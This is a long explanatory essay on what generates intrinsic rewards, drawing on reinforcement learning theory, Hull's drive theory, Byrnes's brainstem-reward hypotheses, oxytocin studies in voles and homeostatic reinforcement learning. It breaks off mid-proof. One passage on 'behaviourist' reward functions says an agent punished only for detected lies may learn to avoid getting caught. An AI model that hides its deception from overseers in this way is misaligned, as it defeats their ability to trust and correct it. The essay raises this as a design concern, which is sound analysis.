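# Why the mechanisms that generate intrinsic rewards (innate values) are hard to specify and model

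## What produces an agent's intrinsic rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent, which may be an animal or a computer program, learns by trial and error from a number called reward. When the reward goes up, the agent becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. Some rewards belong to a task that somebody has set, such as points in a game. Others, called *intrinsic rewards*, come from the agent itself, as when food relieves hunger, a strange object satisfies curiosity, or a smile feels like approval. The intrinsic rewards that an agent has before it learns anything, together with their relative strengths, make up its *innate values*. Some mechanism inside the agent has to compute these rewards. Nobody has fully described that mechanism for any mammal, and engineers who want one for a machine have to invent it.

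### Reinforcement learning in one small example

For example, a mouse might live in a row of three chambers: a nest, a tunnel and a grain store. The chamber it is in is the *state*. Its *actions* are stepping left, stepping right and, in the nest, eating an old crumb. Eating the grain gives a reward of 1, eating the crumb gives 0.5, and anything else gives 0. The trial ends when the mouse eats either one. The rule that assigns these rewards is the *reward function*, and the mouse's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*.

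From the nest the mouse can have 0.5 now or 1 a step later. To compare the two, the theory adds up the coming rewards into a *return*, in which a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

Walking to the grain yields a return of 0 + γ × 1, or simply γ. This is higher than the return from the crumb when γ is 0.9, but lower when γ is 0.4.

The *value function* is the agent's learned estimate of the return that will follow from each state. For a mouse that always steps right, with γ at 0.9, the correct values are 1 for the tunnel and 0.9 for the nest. It does not start out with these. Many algorithms learn them from the gap between what a step brought and what the agent expected:

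δ = r + γ V(next state) − V(current state)

Suppose an experimenter first puts the mouse in the tunnel many times, so that its estimate for the tunnel reaches 1 while its estimate for the nest is still 0. The next time the mouse starts in the nest and steps right, it gets no food, but δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. This positive error strengthens the step, so the tunnel now attracts the mouse because it predicts food.

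All of this takes the 1 and the 0.5 as given. Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that a well-posed problem needs only some bounded function from states (or from states and actions) to numbers, and that the theory leaves out whatever process produces those numbers. Barto, one of the founders of the field, considers this an advantage because the theory could advance without assumptions about the source of reward in each special case. But it also means the theory doesn't explain why grain is worth more than a crumb.

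### The critic moves inside

In the textbook diagram of reinforcement learning, the agent sends actions to the environment, and the environment sends back states and rewards. The rewards come from a component called the *critic*. This is misleading as a picture of an animal, because objects in an animal's surroundings, such as grain, don't send it numerical rewards. Barto and Şimşek redrew the diagram in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Their agent is only the part of the animal that learns from reward, and everything else is environment, which they divide in two. The external environment contains the chambers and the grain. The internal environment contains the rest of the animal, including its blood sugar, core temperature, memories, accumulated knowledge, and the critic.

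Signals then follow a longer loop, in which the external environment produces sensations and the internal environment turns them into states and reward signals for the learner. The learner makes decisions, and the body turns these into actions. Some decisions act only inside the body; Barto's example is the secretion of a hormone.

In this picture, every reward signal comes from the internal region. The critic converts outside events, such as a pat on the head, into signals. The signal from drinking depends on thirst as well as the water, and recalling a memory can produce a signal without any outside event. The new diagram adds structure without changing the mathematics, so the same learning algorithm works whatever the critic computes. But the critic, which the old diagram showed as a small box, now has to contain everything that makes grain worth 1 to this mouse today.

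Barto and Şimşek accept that in this model "all reward is intrinsic", so the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reward needs some other basis. Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that it can't be whether the trigger lies inside or outside the animal. The term "intrinsic motivation" dates from the psychologist Harry Harlow's 1950 report that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without being given anything in return, but the puzzles were objects outside the monkeys. Food is the standard example of an extrinsic reward, but its effect depends on how full the animal is, which is an internal state.

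Barto and Şimşek divide rewards by purpose instead. Extrinsic reward comes from a function written for one problem, such as backgammon, and intrinsic reward comes from a function that helps with a wide class of problems. Barto later settled on a continuum based on how directly a source of reward bears on evolutionary success. In practice, a designer can define extrinsic reward as reward for a task or outcome the designer has set, and intrinsic reward as reward for an activity itself or for an internal condition. By this definition, relief of hunger is intrinsic, although psychologists usually classify food as an extrinsic reward.

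### Hull's drives and Harlow's monkeys

An animal has its primary rewards from the start, whereas a secondary reward becomes rewarding by predicting a primary one, as the tunnel did for the mouse. The American psychologist Clark Hull built an influential theory on this distinction in the 1940s. In his theory, bodily deficits, which he called tissue needs, produce primary drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Anything that reduces a drive reinforces the behaviour that came before it, and a neutral stimulus that regularly accompanies the reduction becomes reinforcing too.

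If Hull had been right about all behaviour, the mechanism that generates rewards could be specified briefly. It would track a few variables and give a reward whenever one of them moved back towards normal. Robot designers still use this idea when they monitor fuel or temperature and reward the robot for each reduction in the deficit.

On Hull's account, curiosity has to be secondary, meaning that an animal explores because exploring has led to food or some other relief. Barto reviews several experiments that went against this. Harlow and two colleagues found that monkeys learned, over many hours, to undo a complex latch puzzle without error, with no food or water as a reward. Under certain conditions hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces rather than eat, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Eating did not fit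 the account well either, since animals ate food that met no apparent need, and its temperature and texture affected how much they ate.

A defender of Hull could reply that the monkeys had learned long before the experiment that handling things leads to good results. Singh and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much opportunity to connect exploring with relief from hunger or pain. Second, a secondary reward loses its power unless it continues to be paired with the primary reward, but the chance to explore remains rewarding without this pairing. The second reason is probably stronger, since it does not depend on a guess about how much an infant could have learned.

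The simplest way to repair Hull's drive theory was to add more drives. Harlow and colleagues proposed a manipulation drive, and other psychologists proposed an activity drive, because the chance to run in a wheel could serve as a reward for learning. In 1959 Robert White objected that such additions would change the idea of a drive beyond recognition, since the new drives do not arise from a tissue need and are not ended by an act of consumption. An exploring animal also seeks out novelty, so an increase in the drive can be reinforcing, whereas Hull's theory attributes reinforcement to a reduction in drive. If a reduced exploratory drive is boredom, the theory implies that boredom should reward exploration, and it does not seem to. White accepted Hull's account of hunger but thought the theory incomplete, and he grouped exploration, manipulation and activity under an urge to deal effectively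 with the environment.

Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards are primary and present from the beginning of life. Like food, they can make whatever predicts them appealing. If so, the mechanism needs terms for the state of the body and for something else that the body's internal sensors don't measure. The experiments don't establish what that something is. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity. Novelty and surprise depend on what the animal already knows, so a mechanism that computes them has to use the animal's memory as well as its senses.

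### Complex, variable and out of sight

Yang (2024), in *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Modeling*, adopts the redrawn picture and identifies the difficulty as "the complexity and variability of the intrinsic rewards (innate values) generating mechanism". Barto had used nearly the same phrase to describe rewarding behaviour, as a reason not to sort rewards by where their triggers lie. Yang keeps that sorting and applies the phrase to the mechanism. This is a stronger claim that needs its own evidence, but Yang mostly asserts it.

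Hull's gauges could not produce a food reward that varies with hunger, texture and temperature, together with a separate attraction to the unfamiliar. Still, complex behaviour does not prove that the mechanism behind it is complex. A short rule that rewards surprise could keep an animal exploring in varied ways for a long time, with most of the variety coming from the world and from what the animal has learned about it.

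Yang also holds that innate value systems differ greatly between individuals, and illustrates this with a drawing of five imaginary people who have different amounts of each need in Maslow's hierarchy of human needs. Barto describes two experiments on change within one individual. Mollenauer trained hungry rats to run down an alley for food, then tested some of them when they were no longer hungry. These rats ran more slowly at once, before they could have learned that the food was now less rewarding. Dember, Earl and Paradise put rats in a figure-eight runway with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes, which flicker past a moving rat, on the walls of the other. Rats that at first preferred the horizontal loop later spent most of their time in the vertical one, while rats that at first preferred the vertical loop rarely switched. When the other loop had plain walls,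 so that the horizontal stripes were the busier pattern, the rats shifted towards the horizontal stripes.

How strongly an unchanged object attracts an animal varies with hunger and familiarity, but the mechanism behind the attraction may stay the same. One fixed rule that takes hunger and familiarity as inputs would produce both effects. Two animals with the same rule but different histories would then appear to have different values, so showing that innate values differ requires holding the inputs constant.

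A further obstacle, which Yang does not discuss, is that in the redrawn picture reward signals stay inside the organism, while sensations and actions cross its boundary. An observer who sees the mouse walk past the crumb to the grain, and who already knows that γ is 0.9 and the crumb is worth 0.5, learns only that the grain is worth more than about 0.56. Even that assumes the mouse was not simply curious about the tunnel. Electrodes are only limited help, because reward-related activity turns up in nearly every part of the brain, the signals tend to rise and fall together, and the best-studied of them, bursts of firing in dopamine neurons, resembles the prediction error δ more than the reward r. The brain probably has no single signal that corresponds to r. The designer of an artificial agent can print r at every step, but it is hard to decide what to compute as r.

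Researchers know little about what produces intrinsic rewards partly because they have focused on other questions. Reinforcement learning textbooks devote a few pages to what the reward function should contain and hundreds to how to maximise it. Researchers who combine neuroscience and AI similarly concentrate on how reward changes what the cortex and basal ganglia have learned, and give little attention to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain much of the machinery for innate reward. Reward function design is barely a field of its own in either neuroscience or AI.

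Researchers disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning, largely because they define the term differently. The brain qualifies under the older usage in psychology, which covers any system in which satisfying results strengthen the actions that led to them, but not if the term covers only the algorithms that machine-learning researchers now publish under that name. Some neuroscientists dislike the term even in its broader sense because it suggests that reward is something in the environment and that the brain maximises an exponentially discounted sum. Barto presents the computational framework as a set of tools, not as a theory of the animal brain.

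The broad sense is enough for writing down what a reward-generating mechanism has to do:

rₜ = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(oₜ, xₜ, mₜ)

The inputs are the observation oₜ, which comes from the senses, and the model mₜ, which is what the agent has learned to predict. The internal state xₜ is the set of variables the mechanism tracks, such as hunger or fatigue. Each term fᵢ computes one number from these, such as the relief of a need or the degree of surprise. The weights wᵢ set how much each term counts relative to the others.

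The mouse's reward could be a weighted sum of two terms. The first, with a weight of 1, is the amount of grain eaten multiplied by hunger, similar to how the psychologist Dalbir Bindra treated motivation as internal state times incentive. The second, with a weight of 0.5, is surprise, which ranges from 0 in a familiar grain store to 1 in a wholly new one. A hungry mouse (hunger 0.9) that eats one portion in a familiar store gets a reward of 0.9. A nearly full mouse (hunger 0.1) that eats the same portion in a new store gets 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. A littermate in the same condition, but with a weight of only 0.1 on surprise, gets 0.2.

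Yang's own reward, a sum of utilities multiplied by needs weights, has this form. The formula rules out very little, since a single term can be the whole reward function. Doubling a term and halving its weight also leaves the reward unchanged, so a weight has no meaning until the scale of its term is fixed. The formula rules out more only if there are limits on what inputs the terms can use and what they can compute, and those limits are tight for a circuit that has to work before the animal has learned anything.

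## What an innate reward circuit can detect

The reward formula has three kinds of input: the senses, the body's internal state and the agent's learned model. Signals from the eyes, skin and bloodstream reach the brain by nearly the same routes in every healthy member of a species, so a circuit that forms before birth can connect to them. But the learned model starts out almost empty, and each animal fills it differently. Much of what people find rewarding or painful, such as a friend's sadness or a rival's success, is represented only as a concept in that model. Specifying an innate reward for such things requires explaining how a fixed circuit could respond to them.

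### One part that learns and one that steers

Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch. A region that learns from scratch starts with random connections and produces nothing useful until experience adjusts them. In *Two subsystems*, part of a 2022 series he last revised in January 2026, Byrnes assigns more than 90% of the human brain to a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem.

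The Steering Subsystem contains rules that the genome specifies, such as "when cold, raise goosebumps". Byrnes compares them to the part of a company's software that attaches a particular tax form for customers in Texas. Some of these rules trigger behavior directly. For instance, a mouse's brainstem has a circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, often a diving bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Other rules send rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. On Byrnes's account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status largely because their brainstems reward different things, while the learning algorithms in their cortex are very similar.

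Each subsystem has its own sensory processing. For vision, the Learning Subsystem has the visual cortex and the Steering Subsystem has a small midbrain structure called the superior colliculus. Byrnes argues that this duplication is necessary, though David Linden's book *The Accidental Mind* treats it as a sign of clumsy design. A mouse's visual cortex may not learn a pattern for expanding dark shapes, and if it does, the neurons that will hold the pattern aren't determined in advance. The genome therefore can't connect those neurons to the running-away circuit, but it can connect neurons in the colliculus, which are in the same place in every mouse.

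Innate detectors are crude. Byrnes expects them to respond to simple blobs and textures of motion. A "spider detector" would therefore also respond to a centipede, and it would miss a venomous spider that sat still. Evolution also could not produce a detector for something as specific as the smell of one particular tree.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk is sympathetic to Byrnes's theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". Fruit flies provide some evidence for the theory's general division of the brain. Smell signals in a fly go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to a separate region called the lateral horn. The mushroom body also receives input from about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to different compartments, as one would expect if the brain used many teaching signals. Although Byrnes describes the cortex as learning "from scratch", he accepts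 that the genome sets its architecture and learning rules, and the hypothalamus and brainstem can change a little with experience.

### Why the genome can't point to a concept

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the name *symbol grounding problem* to the question of how a thinking system's symbols connect to things in the world. Byrnes uses it for a narrower question, which is how an innate circuit can respond to a concept that another part of the brain has learned. For a negative reward that follows the thought "my friend is sad", the problem arises from five premises:

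1. A person acquires this concept during life, since nobody is born with an idea of this friend.
2. The cortex stores it among a huge number of unlabelled patterns, and which neurons hold it depends on random starting connections and on experience.
3. The genome contains no information about which neurons those will be.
4. A circuit that the genome specifies therefore has no ready-made connection from those neurons to a reward.
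5. A friend's sadness nevertheless hurts, and the tendency to feel this way seems to be innate.

Learning doesn't explain the connection, because it needs a signal that marks the right answer, and some circuit would have to detect the friend's sadness to compute that signal. Rough location in the brain doesn't help much either. The genome can ensure that sounds and sights end up in different regions, but hearing that Xiu finds you cute involves the same regions as hearing that Fang does, even though the two can feel very different.

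A critic could reject the second premise and conclude that the cortex does not learn from scratch. Byrnes concedes this possibility in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* but thinks it is wrong. The fifth premise is also open to doubt, because Byrnes supports it with everyday observations, none of which is decisive. His main example is the desire for admiration, which appears very early in children, seems to exist in every culture, and is apparently almost absent in some psychopaths. Adults would also rather be admired by Tom Hanks than by an obscure official who could do more for them.

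In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues more broadly that the genome can't locate learned concepts in the brain. Turner compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the engineer can't write a program that will find the concept "tree" inside the network, because nobody knows how the network will encode it. On this view, the genome can specify a circuit that responds to a cute face, since the cells of the retina are in predictable places, but not one that fires when a person thinks about death, cheating on a partner or somebody's higher status. Turner infers that the inherited machinery is fairly simple and that most human values and biases come from what it leads people to learn.

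A reward circuit might be able to find the concept of a person if it formed in a predictable place, perhaps always at the same position relative to the early visual areas. Turner objects that the cortex is laid out very differently in people who are blind from birth. A circuit that checked the usual place would fail in them, yet they also care about other people. In 2022 Turner put the chance that the genome accesses several such concepts at 8%, then at 3%. In October 2024 Turner raised it to 30%, after researchers developed gradient routing, a method for confining what a neural network learns about a subject to a chosen part of the network. It is unclear whether the genome does anything similar, and such large changes suggest that the estimates rest on little direct evidence.

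One commenter replied to Turner that evolution has solved the problem many times by using a simple innate detector until learning can take over. Imprinting in geese is the clearest case. In Byrnes's sketch of how it could work, a crude detector in the gosling's midbrain responds to anything roughly like a mother from 13 to 16 hours after hatching. Whenever it responds, it sends a training signal to neurons that receive visual input, and these learn what the object looks like. Learning stops permanently after this period. The genome specifies where these neurons send their output, so innate circuits can then use it to reward the gosling for staying near its mother. Goslings also imprint on boots and boxes, the kind of mistake that such a detector would produce.

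Turner answered that imprinting starts from something the senses can detect, so the concept was accessible all along. Turner then asked what the senses could detect as a stand-in for being cheated. For jealousy, the commenter had suggested that innate circuits detect gaze, smiles, dilated pupils, touching and tone of voice, and that the brain learns the rest. This is plausible, but nobody in the exchange offered evidence that these cues would reliably lead to jealousy.

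Organisms were finding food and avoiding danger long before any had a cortex, so the genome already contained circuits for regulating the body. A commenter called Jan suggested that evolution attached the cortex to these circuits through *interoception*, the sense of the body's internal state. On this account, the cortex learns to predict bodily signals, so its concept of a man with a weapon is already linked to the bodily reactions of fear. Turner agreed that some of this probably happens, but doubted that anyone knew that it extends to abstract concepts.

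Both sides accept that innate detectors guide learning, so they are closer than the title of Turner's essay suggests. They disagree mainly about whether the result counts as the genome reaching a concept. That disagreement matters less for specifying the mechanism than whether the reward still works when the detector has nothing to detect.

### A spider in view and a spider nearby

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes compares seeing a big spider with having reason to believe that one is nearby but out of sight. Both situations are dangerous, but an innate circuit can detect only the first.

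Suppose the circuit gives a reward of −1 when a spider is in view and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm forecasts reward by adding one number when the concept "spider nearby" is active and another when "spider visible" is active. A visible spider activates both concepts, and after many such encounters each number might be −0.5, giving the correct total of −1. A nearby spider that the person can't see activates only the first concept, so the forecast is −0.5 and the person avoids that spider too. The fear has generalised through the learned forecast, although the circuit still gives a reward of 0 for an unseen spider.

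This does not last, because whenever the person thinks about an unseen spider, the actual reward is 0, and the error of +0.5 pushes the number for "spider nearby" up. Visible spiders keep pulling the total back to −1. The only numbers that fit both situations are 0 for "spider nearby" and −1 for "spider visible", so the person ends up indifferent to spiders out of sight and can get rid of the fear by closing their eyes. A learner that looks further ahead would keep some fear of a hidden spider as long as hidden spiders tend to come into view, but it could also keep them out of view by not looking.

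Byrnes's solution is to generalise before the reward signal. A *short-term predictor*, a small group of neurons between the learned model and the reward circuit, learns to forecast whether the innate detector is about to fire. Seeing spiders trains it to respond to spider shapes, webs, the word "spider" and a certain corner of the basement. The reward circuit then reacts to both the predictor and the detector. If somebody says there is a spider behind you and the predictor's output is 0.5, you get an actual reward of −0.5. The forecast of −0.5 was right, so there is no error to weaken it.

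This only moves the problem, however, unless something stops the predictor from unlearning in the same way. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem controls when it learns. In symbols, with p for the predictor's output and d for the detector's:

change in p = η g (d − p)

η is the learning rate, and g is 1 while the person is attending to what their eyes see and 0 while they are imagining or remembering, so thinking about an absent spider uses the predictor without changing it. Attention also determines what the predictor learns. If a spider appears while the person is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the brainstem forces their attention onto the spider, so they don't learn to fear Taylor Swift.

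The switch does not cover every case. A person staring at the sofa that hides the spider is attending to what they see, so g is 1, d is 0 and the fear should fade. For such cases, Byrnes also proposes that the brainstem treats the predictor's output as correct for a while. This requires a rule for when to stop. In Byrnes's sketch of a young child's fear of strangers, the brainstem stops once the child has been frightened for some time and nothing bad has happened.

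### Rewards that depend on thoughts

With a predictor in place, a person can get a reward just by thinking. In Byrnes's example, someone realises that a confusing remark an important person made an hour ago was a compliment. They feel pleasure at that moment, although nothing outside their own head has changed.

Most reward functions for artificial agents are what Byrnes calls "behaviourist", because they depend on what the agent does and what results, not on what it is thinking. Such a function can punish only the lies that somebody detects, so an agent may learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning not to lie. A reward function that depended on the agent's thoughts could in principle punish lying whether or not anybody detected it. Byrnes believes that human social rewards depend on thoughts in this way, which would explain how people can feel distress about the suffering of somebody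 they will never meet.

One drawback of this is that people have some control over their thoughts, so they can sometimes get the reward, or escape the punishment, by thinking about something else.

### A proposed circuit for sympathy and approval

Byrnes applies these ideas to social life in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the latest version of a hypothesis that first appeared in 2024. In this hypothesis, innate detectors for faces, voices, gaits and touch all switch on a single signal in the Steering Subsystem. The signal means roughly "I am thinking of another member of my species". A short-term predictor learns to switch it on when the other person is absent.

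The circuit next needs to detect what the other person is feeling. It can't represent most of what that person might be thinking or seeing (the brainstem has no concept of a saxophone, for example), but it can represent pain, pleasure and arousal, which are among the brainstem's own signals. The observer's cortex learns to model these feelings in the observer's own body, and a predictor learns to translate the models back into brainstem signals. The predictor learns only while the observer is attending to their own body.

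Suppose you now see Zoe. The signal for another person comes on, and the brainstem briefly withdraws your attention from your own body. The cortex's model of feelings no longer has to match what your body is doing, so it settles on whatever best fits the rest of your thought about Zoe. If she looks stressed, the predictor produces a stress signal, and because the signal for another person is on, the circuit treats the stress as hers. Byrnes calls this a *transient empathetic simulation*. It is involuntary, lasts a fraction of a second and doesn't always lead to kindness, since envy and gloating also depend on noticing what someone else feels.

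Your feelings about Zoe have to stay separate from Zoe's feelings. If she is a tyrannical boss, a different predictor, which takes visual input, will learn to make you tense whenever she approaches, even when she is relaxed.

The last step turns her feelings into a reward for you. Byrnes presents it as a diagram, and the simplest way to write it is as a product:

r = c · a · k · p

Here c is 1 when the signal for another person is on and 0 otherwise, and p is how much pleasure the other person seems to feel, with negative values for displeasure. The parameter k is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The last factor, a, is your arousal on noticing the person, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. If a friendly neighbour is in pain, with p at −0.8, k at 1 and a at 0.3, your reward is −0.24. If the person is instead a boss you like, with a at 0.9, your reward is −0.72. The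 same pain in an equally important enemy, with k at −1, gives +0.72.

Byrnes had expected that the desire for approval would need a mechanism of its own, because the brainstem would have to detect that Zoe is pleased with you in particular. The same circuit may be enough. It responds most strongly when somebody makes eye contact, turns to face you or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. What you learn to want is therefore mostly that Zoe should feel good when she thinks of you. *Social drives 1* divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

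| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, which leads people to help but also to look away, since both bring relief. Byrnes lists five conditions that weaken sympathy or switch it off: not thinking about the person, not seeing them as a person, seeing them as an enemy, seeing them as unimportant, and believing that they are fine. People therefore have a motive to bring about any of the five when someone is suffering. The circuit also produces sympathy for things that have no feelings, as when somebody worries about upsetting a teddy bear.

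Approval reward is supposed to explain why people seek status and follow norms. A reader of *Social drives 2* (2025) doubted that it could also explain why people punish others for breaking norms. Punishing a liar wins the approval of honest people only if they already see punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so some other motive must have started the practice. Byrnes answered that people first become angry with anyone who makes their lives worse, because that person's k shifts towards "enemy". Onlookers learn what such anger means, and punishing then wins their approval. This seems reasonable, but it depends on how k changes, which Byrnes has not worked out in detail.

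Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the control of attention, and much less confident about the particular circuits, which he calls "oversimplified at best". The evidence is also roughly strongest where he is most confident. The Asterisk essay describes work in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and motivate mice to seek company. It also describes evidence from songbirds that a reward can depend on something learned. Dopamine neurons in a young bird respond to how closely each note matches the song the bird remembers from its tutor, and these error signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate.

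The closest evidence for the sympathy circuit itself comes from rats. Márquez and colleagues found in 2015 that rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats freed trapped rats only when they were on friendly terms with them. Byrnes points out that neither result requires an empathetic simulation, since rats might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. Byrnes also found no evidence that rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike, which we would expect if they had the enemy half of the circuit.

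The rest is conjecture, since nobody has found the signal for another person or the neurons for friend and enemy, and Byrnes can only guess which chemical signals would withdraw attention from the body. Everyday behaviour is a weak test because the proposed circuit has enough adjustable parts to explain helping, ignoring and gloating. A better test would be to find the innate face detector, trace where its output goes and study each target. According to the Asterisk essay, this search would be somewhat speculative without a full map of the brain's connections.

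### Cell types in the hypothalamus

If the Steering Subsystem contains many separate rules, we might expect it to contain many cell types. The Asterisk essay cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The essay argues that this fits Byrnes's division, because a collection of special-purpose rules needs a greater variety of parts than a general learner, which can consist of a few repeated ones.

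*A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (2025) combined gene-activity data on 433,369 cell nuclei from 11 donors. According to *From identity to function*, a later paper by members of the same team, the analysis sorted the nuclei into 452 clusters. The team also compared neurons from three areas of the hypothalamus with their counterparts in mice and found that 33% of the clusters were specific to humans. A complete description of the mouse's reward circuits might therefore leave out much of the human ones.

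The 452 clusters of cells in the hypothalamus don't measure how many rules it contains. The team sorted the cells at five levels of detail, so the count depends on the level chosen, and it includes supporting cells as well as neurons. Gene activity also reveals little about how cells connect or what they compute. A single rule may need several types of cell, each of which may take part in other rules.

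The clusters are hard to interpret. For example, the atlas divides POMC neurons, which help regulate energy balance, into three clusters. *Transcriptome profiling of human hypothalamic agouti-related protein and proopiomelanocortin neurons* (2026) used microscopy to look for a gene that marks one of these clusters and found it in about 15% of POMC neurons, although the atlas's own measure had put the cluster at nearly 5%. Neither figure shows whether neurons in the three clusters have different functions.

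Estimates of the program's length are guesses. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* suggested that the innate reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of pseudocode, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. The commenter's reason was that humans have about 25,000 genes but 100 trillion synapses. This is a good reason to think the genome can't list an adult's desires, but it doesn't show whether the program has 500 lines or 50,000.

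### The voles that bonded anyway

Prairie voles are among the few mammals that form lasting bonds with a mate, and for years researchers attributed this largely to the receptor for the hormone oxytocin. The review *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* (2026) reports that infusing oxytocin into the brains of female voles made them prefer a partner to a stranger, and that adding a drug that blocks the hormone prevented this. The receptor therefore seemed to be a key component of an innate social reward.

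Berendzen and colleagues tested this in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023). They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to produce three lines of voles without a working receptor. In more than one experimental setup, both males and females still preferred their mates to strangers of the opposite sex. Mothers without the receptor gave birth to healthy pups and nursed them.

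Larry Young, a biologist at Emory University who had studied oxytocin in voles for decades, was surprised, but his own group repeated the experiment and got the same result. In Science News' *Prairie voles can find partners just fine without the ‘love hormone’ oxytocin*, Young suggested that timing explained the difference. The drugs acted on adults whose brains had developed with oxytocin, whereas the edited voles had never responded to it. The bonding circuit may normally come to depend on the hormone during development, but develop to work without it if the voles can't respond to it.

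Devanand Manoli, who co-led the 2023 study, concluded that the oxytocin receptor is not the ideal target for treatments that aim to change social behaviour. Young disagreed in The Transmitter's *Mind-blowing study upends conventional wisdom on oxytocin*, because people with autism, for whom researchers have considered such treatments, are not known to lack the receptor from birth. Manoli's laboratory later found that the receptor helps new partners form a preference for each other during their early interactions, in ways that differ between males and females. The same work separated that preference from the rejection of other potential mates.

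The drug experiments correctly showed that blocking oxytocin disrupts bonding in ordinary adult voles. But a model that treated the receptor as the source of the reward would have wrongly predicted that voles without it could not bond. Finding a part that can switch a behaviour off therefore isn't enough to identify the rule that produces the behaviour. This also applies to any neurons that biologists may one day find for Byrnes's circuit.

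### How much learning and culture could do

Some researchers think there is much less to specify. They hold that the brain learns all of its significant mental algorithms from experience and culture, and that the genome supplies only the learning and reward machinery, a rough architecture and a small library of simple circuits. One of Turner's commenters calls this the universal learning hypothesis.

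Supporters can point to several traits that looked innate but turned out to depend on experience. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz thought that newly hatched chicks peck by instinct, but the researcher Kuo traced the pecking to movements the embryo makes inside the egg. Psychologists once thought that humans had a built-in fear of spiders and snakes, but some now think that people merely pay extra attention to such shapes, which makes the fear easier to learn. Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, varies between cultures. When Segall and colleagues tested people from 16 societies in the 1960s, American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari saw almost no illusion.

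There is also some evidence that people can learn to care about somebody. In a study reported by USC Dornsife, researchers linked a person's joy to a reward for the participants, who came to care more about that person. The effect was small but persisted after the rewards stopped. This seems to conflict with Byrnes's spider argument, which implies that such a feeling should fade once nothing rewards it, although fading might take longer than an experiment lasts.

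Innate rewards are still needed. The participants in the USC study already valued the rewards they received, and a tendency to look at spider shapes requires a circuit that detects them. The illusion involves perception, and reward may not vary in the same way. But the learning view makes it less likely that each social emotion needs its own circuit. Babies depend on adults for food and comfort from birth, so they have many chances to learn that attention and approval lead to good things. Byrnes would reply that children want admiration even when it brings them nothing else.

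If Byrnes is right, the hypothalamus should contain one group of cells that responds to friends and another that responds to enemies, even when the animal knows who they are only from experience. If social values are mostly learned instead, a thorough search there might find innate detectors for faces, voices and touch, but little else that is specifically social.

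## Rewards for meeting internal needs

An innate circuit can detect hunger more easily than a friend's sadness, because the blood carries hormones such as ghrelin, which reflects hunger, and leptin, which reflects stored fat. Hull built his theory on deficits of this kind. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) expressed Hull's theory as equations that a learning algorithm can use. "Homeostatic" refers to *homeostasis*, the regulation of variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits.

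### Drive as a distance

Let hᵢ be the current level of need i and hᵢ* its target. The *drive* D is a single number for how far all the needs are from their targets:

D(h) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls:

rₜ = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁)

With n at 4, m at 2 and a target of 0, the drive from hunger alone is the square of the hunger. If an animal's hunger is 3, a portion of food that lowers it by 1 reduces the drive from 9 to 4, which gives a reward of 5. The same portion gives a reward of only 1 to an animal whose hunger is 1. It gives −1 to an animal that is already full, because going past the target raises the drive again. If the first animal also has a thirst of 3, the food reduces the drive only from about 12.7 to 9.8, so the reward is 2.9 instead of 5.

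Experimenters had seen all of these patterns in animals. Hungrier rats work harder for food, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. The equation also produces risk aversion. At a hunger of 3, a guaranteed portion of 1 gives a reward of 5, while a coin toss between nothing and a portion of 2 gives 0 or 8, which averages 4. These matches are modest evidence for the equation, because Keramati and Gutkin chose the range of exponents (n > m > 1) that produces them.

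A sharper test is to compare the drive equation with the older idea that reward is hunger multiplied by the amount eaten. For a hunger of 1 and portions of 1, 2 and 3, multiplication gives rewards of 1, 2 and 3, while the drive equation gives 1, 0 and −3. Keramati and Gutkin therefore predict that a slightly hungry animal will value a medium portion most.

### Why seeking this reward keeps the body stable

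Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that an animal which maximises this reward also keeps its needs as close as possible to their targets. The proof takes a few lines. Writing Dₜ for the drive at step t, the discounted sum of rewards is

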